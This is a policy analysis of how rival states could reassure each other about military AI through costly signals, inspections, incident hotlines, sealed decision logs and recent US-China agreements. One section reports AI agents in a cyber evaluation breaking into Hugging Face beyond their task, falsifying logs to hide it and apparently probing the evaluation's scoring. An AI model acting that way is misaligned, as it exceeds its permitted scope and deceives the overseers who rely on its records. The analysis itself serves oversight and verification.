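In practice, some aggressive governments would have more to hide than others. Suppose State A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that State B is aggressive, and that half of all aggressive governments would have too much to hide to open their AI systems. Of 1,000 states in State B's position, 700 peaceful and 150 aggressive ones would open their systems. If State B did so, State A would therefore lower its estimate from 30 to about 18 percent.

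State B may find it hard to keep its AI systems closed even when opening them would prove nothing. If State A expects every peaceful state to open its systems, it may treat a state that refuses as guilty, as American officials treated Iraq.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by creating costs that they will suffer later if they break their word, or sink costs by doing something expensive immediately, such as mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which fall due later whatever the state does, and reducible costs, which a state incurs immediately but can recover through its later conduct.

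*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's CSET, gives AI examples of all four. Patell and Guest ask which of the four could make a promise of restraint believable.

CSET's examples of tying hands include public policy statements and commitments to test models. State B could promise its own citizens that a person will decide on every use of force, or put the promise into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the US Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. Its argument is about operational risk, but a similar law in State B would also make breaking the promise more politically damaging. The wording of the promise or law would matter. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 American bill on consulting Congress about wars, which defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of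 the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI agents might meet neither condition.

In the example, a penalty of 20 for breaking the promise would cancel what an aggressive State B could gain by exploiting State A. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it. State A still wouldn't know which kind it faced, but it would be safe. Making the penalty large enough is difficult, however. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gains from it, and foreign governments may be unable to punish a State B that AI has made dominant.

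Sunk costs are a less promising signal. One of CSET's examples is a large investment in facilities for testing AI. Suppose State B builds a test centre that would cost a peaceful or an aggressive government the same amount. A peaceful government would pay up to 20 to be trusted, and an aggressive one up to 40. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the peaceful one, so the spending would not show State A which kind it faces. Patell and Guest prove that this always holds in their model, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. The centre's test results might still be useful to State A.

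Instalment costs have the same weakness, because an aggressive State B would be willing to accept them too. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. These could still help State A because they produce evidence while they run, and State A would notice if State B switched them off.

CSET suggests investing in more interpretable models as an example of a reducible cost. An aggressive government could recover that investment as easily as a peaceful one, since it also wants to understand its own planning system. Patell and Guest's proposal to hold chips in escrow is a better example, because State B would lose the chips only if it attacked. Here the chips would have to be worth at least 20 to State B.

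Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in an online experiment with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory. Each participant learned of one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
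|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 2 made the threat more believable than a free signal only when the cost was reducible. It did not help for sunk costs, tied hands or instalments, perhaps because such a small cost suggests that the sender would not accept a larger one. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable for sunk costs and tied hands, but the difference for instalments was not statistically significant.

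The participants were judging a threat by an invented country, so this is weak evidence of how ministers would judge a promise of peace. The wording of the scenarios also seems to have affected the ratings, which ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 for free signals that should have been about equally believable. Still, if ministers judge promises in the same way, the sunk-cost result suggests that State A might be reassured by an expensive gesture that an aggressive State B would willingly make.

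### Small steps that each side can match

State B could begin with a small step and wait for State A to respond. Kydd (2000) argues that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts at the end of the Cold War.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests his model. In it, two states deal with each other twice, usually over a smaller matter first. For example, each might let the other examine one logistics agent this year and, if that went well, take a third of its forces off alert next year.

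In the second round, a peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. An aggressive state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either kind gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *α*. Each state believes the other is peaceful with probability *t*, which is below one half.

An aggressive state that cooperates in the first round loses *α*, whichever kind of state it faces. In return, it has a chance *t* of exploiting a trusting partner for 2 in the second round. It will therefore refuse to cooperate if *α* is greater than 2*t*. A peaceful state loses *α* if its partner is aggressive, but gains *α* now and 2 later if its partner is also peaceful. It will cooperate if *t*(*α* + 2) is greater than (1 − *t*)*α*. The first step therefore separates the two kinds of state if

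2*t* < *α* < 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*).

If each state gives the other a 25 percent chance of being peaceful, the first step should be worth 50 to 100 percent as much as the second. If that chance is 10 percent, the first step should be worth 20 to 25 percent as much.

Some suitable first step always exists, which is why Kydd thinks that peaceful states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But State A and State B would struggle to find a step in such a narrow range, because neither knows exactly how much a step is worth to the other. This difficulty supports offensive realists, scholars who think states have to assume the worst about one another. They argue that reassuring signals are usually either easy enough for an aggressive state to copy or too risky for a peaceful one to send.

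Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money in pairs. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, they made almost 85 percent. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts.

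However, trust mattered more than he expected. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, and government ministers may behave differently, but the result suggests that two peaceful rivals could take a sensible first step and still fail to trust each other.

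*Costly Signals*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper on de-escalation between Russia and Ukraine, is more optimistic that small steps can add up. It recommends a forum where the two sides can also discuss violations. State B would need a similar forum, because a single leaked document or failed test could otherwise end the process.

In Kydd's model both states move at the same time, whereas here State B goes first. State B could limit its risk by opening one minor system and announcing that it will open the next once State A has opened a minor system of its own.

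### Four things State B could do

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists questions to ask about any signal of good intent: how easily someone could fake it, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes once people have a reason to abuse it.

Model specifications are the easiest signal to fake. State B could publish one that respects other countries' sovereignty, then use different instructions inside the ministry. Paying researchers to make models follow the specification would cost more, but Patell and Guest point out that governments and developers want models to do this anyway. State A should therefore count as evidence of peaceful intent only the spending that State B would not have made for its own benefit. Publishing a specification does at least let critics at home and abroad hold State B to it.

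Releasing weights is harder to reverse, because State B cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. But State A's tests would cover only the released model, not the ministry's own version. The signal is weaker still because companies often publish weights to attract users.

A release could also reassure State A by giving away a military advantage. In the first example, an aggressive State B values trust at 40 because it expects to gain 20 by exploiting State A. If State A had an equally good planning system, that gain might disappear, and State A would be safer without learning anything about State B's intentions. This would require State B to release its best model and State A to have enough chips to use it. The release would also arm every other government and criminal group that could run the model.

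Inviting foreign testers could distinguish peaceful governments from aggressive ones, because only an aggressive one has an attack plan for them to find. Whether it does depends on who controls the visit. If State B chooses the system and the date, it can show a decoy, and the chance of exposure might be 5 percent. An aggressive state would then expect to lose only 14 (10 in secrets plus 5 percent of the 80 it would lose if exposed), well below the 40 that trust is worth to it. If the testers could choose any declared system at a day's notice and had a 50 percent chance of finding the plan, the expected loss would be 50, and an aggressive state would not invite them. A peaceful state would, as long as it lost less than 20 in secrets. State B could therefore make its invitation much more informative by letting State A choose what to test.

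Disclosing an incident is informative mainly when the discloser could have kept quiet. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the public and to the European Union's AI Office. A company may disclose because it is candid, the law requires it, or others would have found out anyway.

If State B reported that its AI logistics agent had mistakenly ordered fuel trucks to the border, and did so before State A's satellites could see them, State A would have some reason to believe State B's later reports. But an aggressive State B could abuse this trust by reporting several harmless "malfunctions" so that State A would dismiss real preparations for an attack as another malfunction. State A should therefore ask for logs that it can compare with its own intelligence.

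### Weakness, propaganda or a decoy

State A's officials would interpret any of these acts based on what they already believed. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a dissertation on Cold War signals, argues that cooperation between rivals often depends on whether policymakers believe the other side's signals.

A rival might see openness as weakness. If State B published its planning model, State A could conclude that the model was too poor to be worth protecting, or that State B was afraid and would give way under pressure. These conclusions are more plausible when State B is behind in AI. A state in the lead gives up more by opening its systems, so its openness is harder to dismiss as weakness.

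State A might dismiss a published specification as propaganda, with good reason if State B's conduct contradicted it. CSET warns that American statements about democratic AI could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. State A might also suspect that the system it was shown is a decoy. State B could respond by letting State A compare the tested model with those on the working machines, whereas showing the same system more often would not remove the suspicion.

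Openness could also alarm State A. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure rivals by tightening oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but warn that rivals might take the change as a sign that such weapons were close. Similarly, if State B suddenly published rules against using AI for a first strike, State A might suspect that State B had just built a system that could be used for one.

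State B also doesn't control every signal that State A receives. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A State B company that boasted about a battlefield system could undo months of official reassurance. CSET recommends rehearsing signals in exercises and discussing them with rivals beforehand, which would help State B learn how State A was likely to interpret them.

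### Whether restraint is a needless concession

Some people would object that State B owes its rival nothing. State B would give up secrets, and perhaps military options, to calm a government that might never have attacked. State A could also benefit without offering anything in return.

Patell and Guest discuss this objection in the American case. They reply that restraint is meant to benefit the state that shows it. A preventive war with a powerful rival would do great harm even to a state that was likely to win. Restraint makes sense if keeping the ability to destroy a rival is not worth the risk of such a war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

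This answers the claim that reassurance is a gift to the enemy, but State B still has to weigh what it loses through openness against how much openness reduces the risk of war. In the earlier example, State B loses 20 from war and 10 from openness, so openness is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. If the loss from war were 1,000, a reduction of just over one point would be enough. Great powers are probably closer to the second case, especially if they have nuclear weapons.

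State B should not send a signal that State A will ignore, or one that reveals how to defeat State B, even to avoid a very destructive war. State B could reasonably refuse to publish its planning system's weights but still let State A choose which systems foreign testers examine. If State A then refused to take even a small step in return, State B could stop before it had revealed much.

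## Confidence-building measures short of inspection

State A and State B could make war less likely without examining each other's AI systems. They could agree to warn each other about accidents, announce exercises and keep a telephone line open. These steps, called confidence-building measures, lower the risk that one state misreads the other, but they do not prove that either is keeping a promise.

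A government can use a notice to explain an alarming event before the other side reacts. An agreed procedure can slow escalation, because officers who must phone before acting are less likely to shoot. Regular contact also lets officials learn whom to call, which is why Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before their first AI crisis.

State A would learn almost nothing from these confidence-building measures about what State B's planning system is disposed to do, because an aggressive State B would take part in them as readily as it would make a promise. The measures do help prevent wars that neither government wants.

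### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews often tried to intimidate one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing its crew. An officer on either side could have mistaken such an event for the start of an attack.

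The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Ships watching the other side's fleet had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, though the negotiators set no fixed distance. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They had to signal their manoeuvres in agreed codes and normally give three to five days' notice of anything that would endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, the two sides exchanged information through their naval attachés, and the navies met every year to review complaints.

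The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up ships or admit inspectors. It lasted because both navies wanted to avoid accidents and could deal with each other directly, away from publicity. A captain could also see whether the other ship was obeying the rules. But the agreement could not prevent a collision that one government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

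Similar rules for AI agents would lack some of these advantages. When two ships collide, both crews know about it and can see each other's flags. A victim may not notice a cyberattack for weeks, and software has no flag to show which state is operating it. States therefore need other ways to learn that an incident has happened and which state was involved.

### Hotlines and incident reports

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told the American state-funded broadcaster VOA that a hotline for AI incidents would first require each government to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Outside evaluators working inside the companies might speed up the first step.

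The threshold for reporting is hard to settle. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country should count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If State B's agent quietly entered State A's electricity network and did no damage, State B would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's. This is also the kind of event State A would most likely take for preparation for war.

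A hotline helps only if the other side answers. China and the United States have had a direct line between their defence ministries since 2008. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. A government may stay silent because it is angry, wants to seem unpredictable, or doesn't yet know what happened, and the last reason could be common in incidents involving AI.

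### Shared terms, tests and exercises

Two governments can sign the same commitment and interpret it differently. "Human involvement" might mean that an officer chooses each target, approves a list of targets, or orders an operation and then watches. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had this problem with nuclear terms, and in 2015 they published a joint glossary after several years of work led by China. A glossary for military AI would require similar patience, but neither side would have to reveal a system to write one.

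Exchanging test methods would require more care. State B could tell State A that it runs every simulated crisis both with and without a deadline, since some models become far more aggressive when time is short. State A's engineers could then look for the same fault in their own systems. But a method for breaking a model's safeguards would also be useful to an attacker, so the two states would have to decide which methods to withhold. Sharing methods would make accidents less likely on both sides, but State A would not know from this whether State B had used them on its planning system.

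Advance notice of exercises has a more measurable effect. Suppose State B makes 40 harmless movements of troops or drones a year that look suspicious from space, and State A estimates a 1 percent chance each year that State B will prepare a real attack. Each suspicious movement then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being preparation for an attack. If State B announced 38 of the harmless movements beforehand, the chance for each unannounced movement would be about 1 in 200, and State A could concentrate on those.

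That gain disappears if State B announces its attack preparations as an exercise. Russia and Belarus announced the exercises that kept Russian troops near Ukraine in February 2022. The exercises were due to end on 20 February, but Belarus said that day that they would continue, and the invasion began four days later. A notice is therefore more useful if it gives an end date, because an exercise that runs past that date is a warning.

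The notice also has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket from Norway and took it for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews. State A would also have to give State B's notices to any AI system it used to sort warnings.

### Limits on AI in nuclear command

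In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broad promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, committing to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. A narrower promise that covered only the decision itself would still allow an AI system to give a president a false warning of incoming missiles.

Each government has a selfish reason to keep a promise to limit AI in nuclear command, since none wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake. But a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want some automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order after the leadership was dead, though officers in a bunker still had a part in the decision. A rival could hardly check whether the promise was being kept, because states guard their nuclear command systems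 more closely than almost anything else. The most useful promise would probably name the functions that AI may not perform, so that each government's own officers would know when someone had asked them to break it.

### Sealed logs of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a measure that comes closer to verification. States would record how people controlled each use of a weapon and would keep the records secret unless an incident raised questions. Applied to State B's drones, it could work like this:

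1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the AI system recommended, what the operator ordered, and when.
2. A separate device immediately computes a hash of the record. Each hash also covers the previous one, so State B can't later remove an entry unnoticed.
3. State B sends the hashes to State A or to a neutral body, and keeps the records.
4. After an incident, State A asks for the records from a particular time and place.
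5. State B opens them, and State A checks them against the hashes it already holds.

State A would see no records in peacetime and only a few after an incident. Timestamps in the records would also show whether an officer had approved strikes too quickly to have looked at the evidence.

The method requires recorders that neither side can tamper with, and both states must agree on which incidents entitle State A to request a record. Even if State B were innocent, it might still refuse, or black out parts of the record that revealed a sensor's range.

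These logs are much better evidence that a person made a decision than that nobody did. State B can support a claim that an officer ordered a strike by showing the order. If it claims instead that its agent attacked without an order, it can only show a log with no order in it, and State A will wonder whether somebody gave the order by telephone.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 made this a practical question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his conclusion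 that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The Hugging Face attack shows how officials could unknowingly give a rival a false answer when it first calls about an incident. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July and says it discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. If the victim had been a rival's power company and the rival had called on 14 July, officials could sincerely have denied any involvement. A week later they would have had to withdraw the denial, and the rival would have had good reason to think they had lied. An incident line therefore needs an agreed first answer that promises a search of the logs by a set time, and both sides have to treat that answer as normal.

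Suppose agents running in State B's data centre disrupt the hospitals in State A's capital. State B admits the agents are its own but says nobody ordered the attack. To support this, it could show the instructions the agents received, the messages they exchanged, and what officers did once they found out. METR studied such evidence after the Hugging Face attack and judged, in its August 2026 report, that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. But those agents had falsified logs, so State A should trust only records whose hashes left the data centre before any person or AI had a reason to alter them.

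A sealed log that contains no attack order would reduce State A's suspicion only modestly. Suppose State A initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that someone in State B ordered the attack. An innocent State B could produce such a log 90 percent of the time, and a guilty one could do so 60 percent of the time by giving the order outside the system. The log would then lower State A's estimate to 31 percent.

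State B's conduct afterwards could be better evidence. It could hand over every stolen password, list every machine its agents had entered and explain how they got in. An innocent government would lose little by giving up access it never wanted, but an attacker would lose what it had attacked for. If an innocent State B would do this within a day 80 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent of the time, State A's estimate that State B is guilty would fall from 31 percent to about 5 percent. These figures are invented, and the reasoning fails if the attack has already achieved its purpose, for example if State B only wanted to close the hospitals for one night.

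The question "who ordered it?" may also have no clear answer. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so people had told them to break into systems, though not into that one. State B's cyber command might train its agents on a copy of State A's electricity network, and one of them might reach the real one. The full log would then show that nobody ordered the attack, but also that State B had been rehearsing one. State B might rather be suspected of the attack than prove its innocence by sharing the log.

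State B could also exploit the ambiguity. It could give an agent a vague task and wide access, knowing from its own tests that the agent would probably break into State A's systems, and then report an accident. State A might hold State B responsible regardless of what the log showed, which would give State B a reason to control its agents. But State A's decision about whether to retaliate immediately would still depend partly on whether State B had ordered the intrusion.

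### What governments have agreed since 2023

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states pledge to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The final text dropped the February version's call for human control over nuclear decisions. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not require states to show one another that they have kept their pledges.

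The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month, and both China and the United States supported the call to action there. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for military AI, did not sign.

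Bilateral statements have done slightly better. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was narrow and included no procedure for checking compliance, but it did apply to a specific decision.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The new bilateral boards from their summit covered easier subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* lists AI and military technology among the questions that stayed "outside the room".

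The September summit in Washington produced the incident channel. The Chinese foreign ministry, which kept the term "AI" in its account, said that the two governments would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House described much the same outcome, but said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

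Outsiders could in principle check whether the channel exists and whether the dialogue takes place, but not whether either side uses the channel properly, because neither account defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor, asked AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

In prepared remarks on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would use their next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the remarks, which were an American forecast of the talks and did not specify which tests either side would describe.

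The statement closest to State B's promise came after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, and Bessent is the only source for it. He told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, contains three versions of the rule from him. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In another, the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the third, no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

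A drone that chose and struck a single truck by itself would break the first rule. It might not break the other two, if striking one truck does not count as a major action or if a general had launched the operation that morning. All three rules are weaker than State B's promise that a person will make every decision to use force, because a person can be involved in a decision without making it.

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said but much more general. Udinmwen's *Trump and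 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

The agreement may still have some value, because officers on both sides can now cite their own president against a plan to let software decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. Liao added that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents. The two governments would have to break the agreement's sentence into checkable claims before either could know whether the other was complying.

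### Why both governments hold back

The American government wants to keep its lead in AI. Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Bessent called China getting ahead the country's biggest AI risk. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for the same reason. Shared rules might slow the leader, and detailed incident reports would reveal to a rival what the leader's newest models can do.

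China has the opposite worry. A state that is behind may fear that talks will lock in or reveal its inferior position. Chinese officials have also resisted some military crisis rules, arguing that they would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He suspects September's limited results are already close to the most the relationship allows.

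Other disputes also get in the way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on renting advanced chips remotely, and Beijing objected. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that in December the two governments were arguing over an American warning about the risks of doing business in China, while a fourth meeting of their presidents was due in Miami that month. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if each side can protect the sensitive information it sends.

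The end of New START partly supports him. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits, but its most intrusive verification measures had stopped years earlier. The two countries had carried out more than 300 on-site inspections before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data under it.

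Russia said at the same time that it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A notice reveals far less than an inspection, and Russia had its own reason to send one, since Russians too could die if the United States misread a test launch. The incident line between State A and State B might similarly survive a dispute that ended inspections.
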